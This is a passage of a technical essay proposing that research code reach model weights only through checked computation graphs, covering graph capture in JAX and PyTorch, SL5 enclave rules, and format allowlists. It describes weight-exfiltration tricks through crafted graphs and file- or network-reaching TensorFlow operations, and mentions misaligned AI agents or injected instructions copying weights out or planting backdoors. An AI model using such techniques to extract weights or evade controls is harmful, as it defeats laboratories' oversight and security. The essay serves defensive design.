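# Computation graphs as the only channel between research code and model weights

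## What the graph interface is meant to protect, and how it would work

The weights of a machine-learning model are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. RAND, an American research organisation, described them in its 2024 report on securing model weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Producing them takes heavy spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who copies the file gets the result without paying for it. The companies that train the strongest models therefore want as little software as possible to have access to their weights, but much research consists of running new code on them.

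A computation graph describes a calculation as operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) and the data that flows between them. The graph is separate from the program that produced it. Machine-learning compilers have long used such graphs to make models run faster, and the proposal is to use them as a security boundary too. Research code in Python would run on a machine that has no weights and could send only a graph across the boundary. A small trusted program on the other side would hold the weights, check the graph, compile it, run it and send back the result.

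### Why the weights sit beside so much Python

In ordinary research, nothing separates the code from the model weights. A script loads the weights from a file into tensors with PyTorch or JAX, two widely used Python frameworks, and the process running the script can then read every tensor. This is true even if the tensors are on the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic, because one call copies them back to main memory. Researchers like this access because they can print a layer's values when an experiment goes wrong, swap one matrix for another, or attach a function that records what passes through a layer.

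The same process also runs every package that the script imports. Python has no security boundary between modules within a process, so a plotting library and everything it imports have the same access to the weights as the training loop. Splitting a large model across many machines gives only limited protection, because each machine holds just a slice of the model but usually runs a copy of the same script.

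So whoever controls any of that Python controls the weights. This could be the researcher, if they are working for a competitor or a foreign state. It could be an outsider who has stolen the researcher's login or slipped code into a package that the research code imports, directly or indirectly. It could also be an AI agent whose own aims have gone wrong, or one following instructions that someone planted in a document it read.

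The agent is no longer a marginal case. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to the stock-market filing that Rai summarises in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Relying on the exact number would be a mistake.

The company measured this figure from its own internal records. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or give the share of generated code that reaches production without human edits. The figure also covers the whole codebase, most of which may never run near a model's weights. Even if the true share were half as large, a laboratory could no longer assume that a trusted employee wrote and understood the code in its research scripts.

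The graph design handles all of these attackers the same way. It treats the whole Python process as an untrusted front end that builds graphs, never holds the weights, and may be under an attacker's control from the first line of code.

### The SL5 draft and its signing rule

The usual alternative is to let code run beside the weights only after someone has approved it. A draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, chip makers and government, takes this approach. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels in the RAND report and means security that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. Current best practice falls short of it, and the group writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

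In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues plan for an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on an operation with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The adversary may recruit insiders, corrupt suppliers, break in physically or over the network, read side channels, or feed a model hostile inputs. The standard is mainly intended for a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. The draft also counts misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider, but this version has no measures specific to them.

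The draft places the weights in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave is an isolated subnetwork within a larger network that has no outside connection, and it contains the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all belong inside. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave it. Encryption alone cannot protect the weights, because ordinary accelerators compute on them in unencrypted form.

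An enclave blocks everything that isn't explicitly permitted. All code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it enters, and the draft bans interactive coding environments. The accelerators also check signatures, including those on operator binaries, which are compiled routines for single operations such as matrix multiplication.

The scheme allows unreviewed code, including experiments that AI models write and run, on confined machines in the wider network, outside the enclaves. This works for an experiment that trains a small model from scratch, but one that reads a protected model's internal activations or changes its weights has to run in the enclave. For that work, a researcher who wanted to average over a different dimension would have to wait for a test and a signature, and could no longer change a line, look at the result and change it again.

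### Signing the executor once

With a graph interface, the laboratory would test and sign the trusted executor, the program that holds the plaintext weights and accepts, checks, compiles and runs graphs. It would sign again only when it updated that program. The graphs themselves would not need signatures, even if researchers submitted thousands a day. The trusted code base, meaning all the software that must be correct for the weights to stay protected, would consist of the executor, its compiler, and the drivers and firmware beneath them, and would not grow with every experiment. Thiergart and colleagues already allow for API access across the enclave boundary, and the executor would be an unusually broad API of this kind.

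The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, gives reason to doubt that unsigned graphs respect the signing rule. It describes models as programs encoded in graphs, and treats the use of an untrusted graph as "equivalent to running untrusted code". It advises anyone who must use one to do so in a sandbox. On that view, the executor would routinely run unsigned programs beside the weights.

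Another practical difficulty is that compiling a new graph produces new accelerator code that nobody has signed. The executor could sign its own compiler's output, or it could use only chains of operator binaries that the laboratory signed in advance. Chaining could allow what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker arranges individually authorised operations into a sequence that carries data out. They suggest letting firmware accept only approved sequences, or restricting work to verified fused kernels, which combine several operations in one routine. Both restrictions are hard to reconcile with letting researchers invent their own sequences.

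The interface therefore serves the purpose of the signing rule only if programs in its graph language can do arithmetic on tensors and nothing else. The laboratory also needs some further control on what that arithmetic can reveal.

### A small example

Take a model with a single layer. It multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W and applies softmax, which turns each row of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The function then compares those probabilities with the correct answers y and returns the mean loss, a number that falls as the model puts more probability on the right answers. In Python, with JAX:

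```python
import jax.numpy as jnp

def mean_loss(x, W, y):
    e = jnp.exp(x @ W)
    p = e / e.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)       # softmax
    return -(y * jnp.log(p)).sum() / len(x)    # mean loss
```

The same calculation can take the form of a graph in StableHLO, the versioned form in which frameworks hand programs to the XLA compiler. Here x holds 32 examples of 512 numbers each, and the model chooses among 1,000 answers:

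```mlir
func.func @mean_loss(%x: tensor<32x512xf32>,
                     %W: tensor<512x1000xf32>,
                     %y: tensor<32x1000xf32>) -> tensor<f32> {
  %zero   = stablehlo.constant dense<0.0> : tensor<f32>
  %n      = stablehlo.constant dense<-32.0> : tensor<f32>
  %logits = stablehlo.dot_general %x, %W, contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
            : (tensor<32x512xf32>, tensor<512x1000xf32>) -> tensor<32x1000xf32>
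  %e      = stablehlo.exponential %logits : tensor<32x1000xf32>
  %sum    = stablehlo.reduce(%e init: %zero) applies stablehlo.add
            across dimensions = [1]
            : (tensor<32x1000xf32>, tensor<f32>) -> tensor<32xf32>
  %b      = stablehlo.broadcast_in_dim %sum, dims = [0]
            : (tensor<32xf32>) -> tensor<32x1000xf32>
  %p      = stablehlo.divide %e, %b : tensor<32x1000xf32>
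  %logp   = stablehlo.log %p : tensor<32x1000xf32>
  %t      = stablehlo.multiply %y, %logp : tensor<32x1000xf32>
  %total  = stablehlo.reduce(%t init: %zero) applies stablehlo.add
            across dimensions = [0, 1]
            : (tensor<32x1000xf32>, tensor<f32>) -> tensor<f32>
  %loss   = stablehlo.divide %total, %n : tensor<f32>
  return %loss : tensor<f32>
}
```

This version is simplified. A real tracer gives the values less readable names and adds a step or two, and production code first subtracts the largest score in each row so that the exponential does not overflow.

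An operation is one named calculation from a fixed set, such as `dot_general`, which here multiplies two matrices. An attribute is a setting on an operation, fixed while the graph runs. For example, `dimensions = [1]` makes the first `reduce` add along each row. A tensor's shape is its size in each dimension, so `32x512` means 32 rows and 512 columns. The `f32` after it is the element type, a 32-bit floating-point number. The inputs are the tensors that the graph receives from outside (`%x`, `%W` and `%y`), and the output is what it returns, here the single number `%loss`. The names with percent signs show how data flows, since each one appears where an operation produces a value and wherever another operation uses it.

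The text contains shapes for W and no values. A front end can write the whole graph without ever having seen the matrix.

### One request from start to finish

1. Trace. The front end runs `mean_loss` on placeholder tensors, which have shapes but no values, and records each operation as it happens. The result is the graph above.
2. Send. The front end turns the graph into bytes and sends it to the executor with the values of x and y. For W it sends a weight handle, a reference such as `model-7/output-layer` that names stored weights without giving access to their contents. The Python source and its packages stay behind.
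3. Check. The executor parses the bytes and compares every operation and attribute with its allowlist, refusing anything that is not on it. It works out the shapes afresh: 32×512 times 512×1000 must give 32×1000. It can also see before running anything that the output is one number of four bytes.
4. Compile. The executor's compiler turns the graph into code for the accelerator, typically merging several operations so that the chip makes fewer trips to memory.
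5. Bind the weight handle. The executor looks up the handle, confirms that this user may compute with this matrix and that its shape matches, and connects it to `%W`.
6. Run. The accelerator carries out the calculation on the plaintext weights.
7. Return. The executor sends the loss back, and the Python program prints it or uses it to decide what to send next.

The order of steps 4 and 5 means the compiler could run in a separate process that holds no weights, because compilation needs shapes but not weight values. The compiled code would still run where the weights are held.

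### Four conditions

The proposal works only if the graph can represent the research code, the permitted operations cannot access anything outside the graph, the executor withstands hostile graphs, and the results do not leak the weights. A hostile graph is one built to make the executor misbehave or to smuggle weights into the graph's output.

Whether code can be captured as a graph mostly affects how useful the interface is, but it also affects security. The example traces cleanly because its control flow doesn't depend on computed values. The tracer could not evaluate a Python line such as `if p.max() > 0.9:`, because it has no value to test. When an experiment can't be captured, the laboratory must rewrite it, abandon it or grant an exemption, and an exemption for ordinary Python lets that code run alongside the weights again.

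Every operation in the example makes new tensors from existing ones, and none opens a file or a network connection. Some graph formats in practical use also let a graph run a function from an outside library, include its own accelerator code, or call back into Python. Any of these features undoes the separation between research code and model weights, however carefully the executor handles the rest of the graph.

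The executor is also ordinary software, and its compiler may be very large. A graph that uses only permitted operations might still trigger a memory error in the parser, the compiler or the compiled code through absurd tensor shapes or strange combinations of operations. An attacker who exploits the error may be able to run their own machine code in the process that holds the weights, without using any escape hatch.

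The results can still leak information about W. The loss depends on W, so even four bytes of it reveal something. An executor could prevent this by returning nothing, but then it would be useless for research.

### Two goals that come apart

Keeping an attacker's code from running beside the weights does not keep the weights secret, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the attacker deletes every operation after `dot_general`, returns `%logits`, the product of x and W, and fills each row of x with zeros except for a single 1. Multiplying such a row by W picks out one row of W, so each request returns 32 rows of the matrix, and sixteen requests return all 512. The attack uses one permitted operation as specified and doesn't exploit a bug.

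The first goal still matters a great deal because an attacker who can run code in the executor can read the weights directly and ignore any output budget, the executor's cap on how many bytes of results may leave in a given time. Only a limit outside the executor, such as the SL5 draft's hardware cap, would still constrain them. If the attacker can only send graphs, every result passes through the executor's checks, which can measure, restrict or refuse it before it leaves.

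A third risk is sabotage. Fine-tuning requires permission to update weights, and a graph with that permission could damage them or plant a backdoor without disclosing any information.

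## Capturing research code as a graph

Researchers write Python, but the executor accepts only graphs, so front-end software has to convert the Python into graphs. JAX and PyTorch both include tools for this, which their developers built mainly to make models run faster. JAX limits what researchers can write, which keeps capture simple. PyTorch allows almost any Python and then has to extract graphs from it, which is harder and sometimes fails.

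### Tracing in JAX

JAX turns the `mean_loss` function from the earlier example into StableHLO in four steps:

1. JAX swaps each argument for a placeholder. The one for W holds only the shape 512×1000 and the element type `f32`.
2. Python runs the function line by line as usual. At `x @ W` there are no numbers to multiply, so JAX checks that the shapes fit, records a matrix multiplication and returns a new placeholder of shape 32×1000.
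3. When the function ends, JAX has a complete record, which it calls a jaxpr (short for "JAX expression").
4. JAX lowers the jaxpr, which means translating each of its operations into one or more StableHLO operations.

Lightly simplified, the jaxpr begins like this:

```
{ lambda ; x:f32[32,512] W:f32[512,1000] y:f32[32,1000]. let
    a:f32[32,1000] = dot_general[dimension_numbers=(([1], [0]), ([], []))] x W
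    b:f32[32,1000] = exp a
    c:f32[32] = reduce_sum[axes=(1,)] b
    ...
```

None of the Python remains in it. The call `len(x)`, for example, ran during tracing and left behind only the constant 32.

JAX's export function accepts a shape and element type in place of each array, so the front end can trace a function without the weights. It can also do so without the chips. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* lists, as one use of export, tracing a function on a machine that lacks the accelerator it will later run on, though the page covers this as a convenience and not as a way to keep anything secret.

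The researcher has to name the target hardware, because JAX otherwise lowers the code for the exporting machine's hardware. If a model is spread over many chips, the exported graph refers to logical devices. A researcher could therefore use a laptop to export a graph for hundreds of accelerators, as long as the executor runs it on the same number.

JAX requires users to write programs that fit its capture mechanism, as Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PyTorch 2*, the paper that introduced PyTorch's current compiler. Functions must be pure, meaning they compute a result from their arguments and change nothing else. An ordinary Python `if` can't depend on a tensor's values.

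### How torch.compile finds graphs in PyTorch code

People wrote PyTorch models for years without any such rules, and many models use custom classes, outside libraries, logging or disk access. PyTorch's `torch.compile`, which a researcher wraps around a function to speed it up, has to handle such code.

Its front half, TorchDynamo, works on bytecode, the simple instructions that Python translates source code into before running it. Just before Python runs a function, TorchDynamo goes through the function's bytecode one instruction at a time, using fake tensors as placeholders. When an instruction adds two tensors, TorchDynamo adds a node to an FX graph, PyTorch's own graph representation. If an instruction changes a list or a dictionary, TorchDynamo tracks the change outside the graph.

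The resulting graph is valid only under certain conditions, such as an input having ten elements or a setting still being `True`. TorchDynamo records each condition as a guard, which it checks before reusing the graph. In an example from *Dynamo Overview* (Ansel and You, 2025), the guards cover each tensor's size, element type and device, among other properties. If a guard fails on a later call, TorchDynamo captures the function again and recompiles it.

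TorchDynamo can't capture some instructions in a graph, such as calls to some outside libraries. When it reaches one, it makes a graph break. It compiles the operations it has gathered so far, lets Python run the instruction, and starts a new graph after it. A single function can therefore become several graphs with Python code between them.

In ordinary use, graph breaks don't threaten secrecy, because the Python code can already read the tensors. With a graph interface, the Python between two graphs runs on the front end, and it can continue only if the executor sends back the values it needs. Each break therefore discloses those values, so a laboratory must either forbid breaks or count them against the output budget. PyTorch's `fullgraph=True` setting turns every break into an error.

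### Where PyTorch's graph should cross the boundary

The final output of `torch.compile` is code, so the front end should not send it. By default, TorchDynamo passes its graphs to TorchInductor, which generates programs in Triton (a language for writing GPU code) or in C++ for CPUs. TorchInductor also generates Python or C++ wrapper code that allocates memory and launches those programs. If the front end sent this output, the executor would be running code from an attacker and would have no easy way to check it, because deciding whether a C++ program does only tensor arithmetic is much harder than comparing a list of operations with an allowlist.

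So the graph has to leave PyTorch before it reaches TorchInductor, and the executor has to generate the low-level code itself. PyTorch makes this fairly easy, because a compiler backend is a function that takes a graph and example inputs and returns something Python can call. A backend for the graph interface could send the graph to the executor and return a function that makes the remote request.

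An FX graph alone isn't a precise enough format. According to *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, by the PyTorch developer ezyang (2025), FX doesn't restrict which operations may appear in a graph. The front end therefore needs to translate the graph further, into operations from ATen, PyTorch's library of basic tensor operations.

PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) gives operator counts for three levels of this translation. The default level allows about 3,000 operators, including ones that overwrite their inputs. Removing the operators that overwrite their inputs leaves about 2,000. Breaking complicated operators into simpler ones reduces the number to about 180, which a security team could plausibly review one by one.

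### torch.export and ONNX

`torch.export` uses much of the same machinery as `torch.compile` but must capture the whole program in a single graph. If it can't trace something, it stops with an error, and the researcher has to rewrite the code or supply more information. The resulting graph suits the interface well because it can run without Python. The model's weights also appear in the graph as named inputs, such as `p_conv_weight`, and an executor could attach weight handles to them.

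`torch.export` has two modes. Strict mode analyses the program's bytecode with TorchDynamo. Non-strict mode, which PyTorch recommends, runs the program in the normal Python interpreter and records the tensor operations as they happen. This also runs any other code in the program, including an attacker's. That is acceptable on a front end without weights, but the executor must accept only finished graphs and never trace anything itself.

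Non-strict capture can also miss calls that aren't tensor operations. In PyTorch's example, a model adds `id(x)`, a number identifying a Python object, to a tensor, and the graph contains no record of the call to `id`. This is a correctness problem for the researcher, but it gives an attacker no new capability.

ONNX export relies on PyTorch's tools to capture a program, then translates their output into ONNX operations. When Ansel and colleagues wrote in 2024, it used PyTorch's older capture tools, and some of the ONNX operations it needed did not exist. A program could fail at either stage. The ONNX team was working on a replacement based on TorchDynamo, which removes the older tools' limits but still requires the translation.

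### A training step that branches on its loss

Training sometimes hits a bad batch of data that makes the loss jump. A researcher might want to take a smaller step when that happens:

```python
def train_step(W, x, y):
    loss, g = loss_and_grad(W, x, y)    # forward and backward pass
    if loss > 5.0:                      # a spike
        g = 0.1 * g
    return W - 0.01 * g, loss
```

The gradient `g` gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and the last line moves the weights the other way.

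During JAX tracing, `loss > 5.0` produces a placeholder for a true-or-false value. The `if` needs an actual value, so JAX stops with an error. The result is worse with PyTorch's older tool `torch.jit.trace`, which runs the function on real example inputs and records only the operations that happen. If the example batch has a normal loss, the graph omits the branch and will never shrink the gradient, even during a loss spike. Ansel and colleagues demonstrate the same fault on a smaller function.

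`torch.compile` breaks at the `if`. The first graph computes the loss, the gradient and the comparison. Python then uses the result of the comparison to select one of two continuations, each of which becomes a separate graph. `torch.export` doesn't allow the break and reports an error.

If a laboratory did permit the break across its boundary, only the true-or-false value would need to reach the front end, because the gradient could stay in the executor behind a handle. Even at one bit per step, an attacker who chooses the condition could extract a particular weight by testing whether it is greater than 0.3, then 0.35, and so on until they have its value. A break that calls NumPy, a Python library for ordinary arrays, on a layer's activations would send out the whole tensor.

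A conditional operation avoids the disclosure. In JAX, the researcher replaces the `if` with this:

```python
    g = jax.lax.cond(loss > 5.0,
                     lambda g: 0.1 * g,    # spike
                     lambda g: g,          # normal
                     g)
```

JAX traces both small functions and puts both in the graph. An equivalent in StableHLO is:

```mlir
%spike = stablehlo.compare GT, %loss, %limit
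         : (tensor<f32>, tensor<f32>) -> tensor<i1>
%g2 = "stablehlo.if"(%spike) ({
        %small = stablehlo.multiply %g, %tenth : tensor<512x1000xf32>
        stablehlo.return %small : tensor<512x1000xf32>
      }, {
        stablehlo.return %g : tensor<512x1000xf32>
      }) : (tensor<i1>) -> tensor<512x1000xf32>
```

The accelerator now selects which branch to run, and the front end receives nothing until the step ends. The executor can check both branches before running either. Both must return tensors of the same shape and type.

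PyTorch has a similar operation, `torch.cond`. It also has `torch.where`, which computes both alternatives and keeps one. Kashmira, Flautner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of computing both on one real model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, in *GraphMend*, their paper on a tool that rewrites Python source to remove graph breaks. The GPU was busy for 99.64 milliseconds, against 99.60 for a version with a single branch. They preferred `torch.where` because `torch.cond` makes the processor and the GPU wait for each other. `torch.cond` would make more sense if one branch required a great deal of computation.

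### Loops, shapes, random numbers and printing

Tracing unrolls a Python loop, so the graph of a model with 80 identical layers contains 80 copies of the layer's operations. Unrolled graphs can still be small. In JAX's example, a loop of a thousand cosines takes up 9,220 bytes. The bigger problem is compilation time, which grows with the number of layers. Both frameworks have loop operations, such as `scan`, that contain the body only once. A loop that ends when an error falls below a threshold has to use one of these operations, because its length depends on computed values. The executor can't always predict how long such a loop will run, so it needs a time limit.

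Shapes are also fixed by default. JAX traces a function again for every new combination of input shapes, and a program exported from PyTorch with a batch of 32 rejects a batch of 64. Both frameworks let the researcher mark a dimension as variable.

Capture is harder when the shape of a result depends on the data, as when a program selects only the positive elements of a tensor. GraphMend can't repair these cases. One of the three models it failed to improve at all was a mixture-of-experts model with 15 such breaks. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the number of tokens each sub-network receives changes with the input. A researcher can instead give every sub-network a fixed number of slots, but empty slots waste arithmetic, and the model may drop tokens when the slots run out. Fixed shapes let the executor work out the size of a result before it runs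 the graph.

Capture can break random number generation without raising an error. Ansel and colleagues show that an older PyTorch tracer ran `torch.rand` once during capture and stored the result as a constant, so every later run would use the same numbers. Calling NumPy's random functions in JAX has the same effect. JAX's own random functions avoid this by taking a key as an argument. The generator then becomes part of the graph, and the front end sends a fresh key with each request.

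Logging calls account for 52 of the 147 graph breaks in the GraphMend test set, and they are the only cause of breaks in twelve models. The messages contain only fixed text, such as deprecation warnings, so a front end could print them during tracing. A tensor's value doesn't exist yet during tracing, so the graph has to return it as an extra output, which the executor counts against the budget, and the front end prints it afterwards. A host callback could also print the value, but it would run Python beside the weights.

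PyTorch code often overwrites tensors in place to save memory. PyTorch can rewrite the graph captured from such code so that every operation makes a new tensor, and the updated values then appear among the graph's outputs. For a training step, those outputs would include the new weights. The executor must store the weights behind a handle and not return them to the front end, even though the graph lists them as outputs.

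### Gradients and the optimizer

Training adds to the forward calculation a backward pass, which computes the gradient for every weight, and an optimizer, which uses the gradients to update the weights. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which can take up more memory than the weights and can reveal information about the weights.

In JAX, `jax.grad` turns a function that computes a loss into one that computes its gradient, and it works on placeholders. A researcher can therefore trace a whole training step as one graph. The graph takes the weights, optimizer state and a batch of data, and produces new weights, new optimizer state and the loss, which is the only output that has to leave the executor.

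JAX can also export just the forward function with its derivatives attached, up to a chosen order. But after loading, that version doesn't support JAX's other transformations, such as applying a function to a whole batch at once. It is simpler to take the derivatives and apply the other transformations on the front end, then export the complete step.

Ordinary PyTorch derives the backward pass as the program runs, by recording the forward operations and working back through the record. The AOTAutograd component does this in advance on fake tensors and records both passes in one joint graph. `torch.compile` then normally splits that graph in two at the point that saves the most memory.

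The optimizer update becomes another graph. Saroufim explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that TorchDynamo captures the forward pass and the optimizer step, while the researcher's call to `.backward()` still goes through PyTorch's usual gradient engine. A remote version would send at least three graphs per step and expose the tensors passed between them only as handles.

A researcher who wants a single graph can put the gradient calculation inside the function and trace it with `make_fx`, a PyTorch tool that sends fake tensors through a program and records the ATen operations. ezyang warns that working with such graphs takes PyTorch expertise, partly because connecting them back to the gradient engine is complicated. A graph that already contains the gradients and the update doesn't need that connection. `torch.compile` can't differentiate twice through a compiled region, so some research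 on second derivatives has to be captured another way.

### How much code the tools capture

The most important measure for the interface is how many programs come out as one whole graph. Ansel and colleagues tested TorchDynamo on three sets of models in 2023, and Kashmira and colleagues later tested PyTorch 2.12 on 195 models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

| Test set | Models | Captured without a graph break | Measured by |
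|---|---|---|---|
| TorchBench (highly cited open-source projects) | 80 | 52 (65%) | Ansel and colleagues |
| Hugging Face selection | 46 | 41 (89%) | Ansel and colleagues |
| TIMM (vision models) | 62 | 62 (100%) | Ansel and colleagues |
| Larger Hugging Face selection | 195 | 168 (86%) | Kashmira and colleagues |
| The same, after automatic rewriting | 195 | 189 (97%) | Kashmira and colleagues |

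TorchBench is probably the closest of these to research code, since its models come from many different authors. It also has the worst results. TorchDynamo failed completely on six of its models, and 16 others had ten or more graph breaks. Ansel and colleagues had switched off PyTorch's support for NumPy, so TorchDynamo may well do better on them now. The TIMM models did so well partly because their maintainers had already adapted them for an earlier capture tool.

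The newer figures are encouraging, but they cover forward passes of finished models, and half-finished experiments are likely to be messier. The figures also don't directly measure `torch.export`, which can reject programs for other reasons.

Automatic rewriting would help a laboratory that wants to use the interface. GraphMend removed 107 of the 147 breaks, and the models it changed produced exactly the same outputs as before. Such a tool would run on the front end, so a mistake in it could spoil an experiment but couldn't expose the weights. A coding agent could do the same kind of rewriting.

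For large-model training, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Chu, Viros i Martin and Vaughan (2024), in *Maximizing Training Throughput Using torch.compile and FSDP*, reported that Meta's own implementation of Llama had many graph breaks, which they had to address before training with it. A year later, ezyang wrote that PyTorch's developers did not generally expect to trace through highly optimised distributed training code, which teams often write by hand. He considered JAX years ahead of PyTorch in using a compiler to distribute work across many chips.

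PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes compiling a full reinforcement-learning loop, in which a model generates answers and then trains on them. This cut the time from 446 seconds to 70 for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. But `torch.compile` allows Python code to run between graphs, so the result doesn't show that the whole loop could cross a boundary as one graph.

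### What it costs to change the code

Every edit that changes the graph requires tracing and compiling again. Measurements by Kashmira and colleagues of `bart-large-cnn`, a small text summariser, give an idea of the delay. Its first forward pass took 12.18 seconds, 80% of which was spent compiling its eight graphs. A version repaired to remove the graph breaks took 0.58 seconds, but mostly because compilation finished before the measured pass began.

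Large models take longer to compile, and by default `torch.compile` runs on the GPU cluster, where expensive chips sit idle until it finishes. A separate compiler process without weights could move most of this work to cheaper machines. Some of the work would still need a GPU, because TorchInductor tries several matrix-multiplication routines and keeps the fastest.

Many edits, such as changes to the data, the plots or the order of experiments, don't need a new graph. TorchDynamo treats an ordinary Python number as a constant, so trying twenty learning rates could mean twenty compilations. If the learning rate is an input tensor, one compilation is enough. The executor can store each compiled graph under a hash of its contents and reuse it when the same graph arrives again.

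PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to Google's XLA compiler, already captures graphs with a method called Lazy Tensors. Python runs normally while the system defers tensor operations, gathers them into a graph, and sends it off when the program needs a value. This method would feel the most natural to a researcher working interactively, but it rebuilds the graph on every iteration. Ansel and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 38% for inference and 90% for training, compared with 5% and 1% for TorchDynamo. A line such as `print(loss.item())` makes the program wait for the result, and with a remote executor that wait would include a trip across the network.

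Debugging is slower too. A researcher can step through the Python on the front end with random weights or a small public model, which will catch wrong shapes and most simple mistakes. The compiled version may give slightly different results, because the compiler skips some rounding steps and adds numbers in a different order. If the loss becomes invalid only with the real weights, then to find the cause the researcher has to add intermediate values to the graph's outputs, compile it again and use more of the output budget.

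## Choosing a graph format and the operations to permit

The format in which a captured graph crosses the boundary limits what the graph can make the executor do. Some formats contain little besides arithmetic, while others have built-in operations that read files, print messages or contact other machines. These operations have ordinary uses, but an attacker can also use them without finding a bug.

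### Why TensorFlow's own format is unsuitable

TensorFlow stores a graph as a GraphDef. It usually saves the GraphDef in a SavedModel, a folder that also contains the weights. Under TensorFlow's security policy, untrusted graphs count as untrusted code because the operations they can use are so powerful.

The policy also covers `tf.train.Server`, which resembles the trusted executor without its checks. It runs graphs it receives over the network and accepts connections from anywhere without authorisation, so anyone who can reach it can run code with the privileges of the account that started it. TensorFlow's maintainers built it for internal networks only. They don't count attacks that depend on discouraged uses as vulnerabilities, so a laboratory that connected this server to an untrusted front end could not expect a fix.

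Keeping the graph separate from the weights doesn't limit what the graph can do. *secureTF* (2021), a design for running TensorFlow in hardware-protected memory, lets users define a graph in Python, export it and run it from C++, with the weights in a separate checkpoint file. This removes Python from the process that runs the graph, as the graph interface would, but TensorFlow's C++ runtime can also read files and open connections. secureTF is meant to protect the person who wrote the graph from whoever operates the machine, whereas with the graph interface the person who wrote the graph may be the attacker.

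### Built-in operations that reach files and networks

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025), a conference paper from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a search for the operations that make TensorFlow graphs dangerous. The researchers gave an LLM agent the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 and tools for searching its documentation and the web. For each source file, the agent had to work out which functions are kept in a saved model and whether any of them could read or write files, or send or receive data over a network. The researchers then checked its findings by hand.

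Some operations can access files or the network even though their main purpose is something else. `PrintV2`, which prints a tensor, can append to a file. `DebugIdentity`, which passes a tensor through unchanged so that a debugger can inspect it, can send the tensor to another machine. In both, a text setting determines where the data goes, so a reviewer who looked only at the operation's name could easily approve it. Other examples are two operations that read files while loading data or lookup tables, one that saves tensors to a file, and two that contact a server.

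`DebugIdentity` is probably the worst of these for a trusted executor, because a graph could use it to send a weight matrix to an outside server without the matrix appearing among the graph's outputs.

The paper's two demonstration attacks are weaker evidence than its list of operations. One reads a file and sends it to a server, and the other downloads a script and sets it to run when the victim next opens a shell. As printed, both use `tf.py_function`, which runs a Python function inside a graph. TensorFlow doesn't save the body of that function with the graph, so the attacks probably wouldn't work against someone who had only the saved model. They therefore don't prove that a graph can carry out a whole attack without Python.

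Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 APIs in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that persist in a saved model. They used 20 of these APIs to build four attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker a shell. Others have since run the published attacks. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes how the code-execution attack writes a Python file that replaces widely used libraries when a program imports them. An operation that can only write files is therefore often enough to run code.

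### Why scanning for bad operations is weaker

If a laboratory kept a rich format and scanned each graph for dangerous operations, the scanner could miss some attacks. Public model-sharing sites already scan uploads, but Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and a scanner called ModelScan detected none of the attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried on them. Nabeel and Starov explain that scanners look for obvious names such as `ReadFile` and miss operations that reach files indirectly.

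A scanner needs a complete list of dangerous operations, and any new release of the framework can add more. It also has to distinguish malicious uses from legitimate ones, since a harmless language model may need to read its vocabulary from a text file. Nabeel and Starov suggest having an LLM look for suspicious sequences of operations, such as finding files, reading them and sending data out. This would probably catch more attacks, but the LLM would be reading text written by the attacker, and Nabeel and Starov still recommend a sandbox for any model from an untrusted source.

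An allowlist only needs to identify safe operations. It blocks any operation nobody has reviewed, including those added in a recent update, and nobody has to judge what the graph's author intended. A missing entry also does less harm in an allowlist, where it makes a researcher wait for a review, than in a scanner's list, where it may let an attacker get the weights.

Reviewers can still get an allowlist wrong, for example by approving `PrintV2` because printing sounds harmless. The list therefore has to cover each operation's settings as well as its name, and the format has to be small enough for people to review all of it carefully.

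Another option is to monitor the graph while it runs. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* presents a monitor called RE-MOAT, which detected all four of Zhu and colleagues' attacks during inference. A similar monitor would be a sensible backup for an executor, because a program that only does tensor arithmetic rarely needs to open a new file or connection. But such a monitor acts only after the hostile graph has started running next to the weights. Detecting four known attacks is also weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

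### Comparing the formats

StableHLO is much more restrictive than GraphDef. The *StableHLO Specification* from OpenXLA, the open-source project that maintains XLA, defines the format as a "closed set" of operations. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO* overview, there are about 100, each with a verifier that checks that the operation is well formed.

It also helps that StableHLO allows text only as a fixed setting, so a graph can't compute a file name while it runs. TensorFlow allows tensors of text, and its policy warns that if a graph builds a file path from a stored value, someone who tampers with the checkpoint can change which file the graph opens.

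The table compares StableHLO with the main alternatives. HLO has its own row because it contains instructions that StableHLO does not.

| Format | Operations | Built-in input and output | References to outside files | Extension points | Maintainers' position on untrusted graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow GraphDef | 1,083 APIs that persist in saved models | Files, network, printing, debugging | Yes, including paths computed at run time | Custom operations, calls into Python | Assume they can run arbitrary code |
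| StableHLO | About 100 | Infeed, outfeed, send, receive | None defined | Custom calls | Compiling by the recommended routes should be safe |
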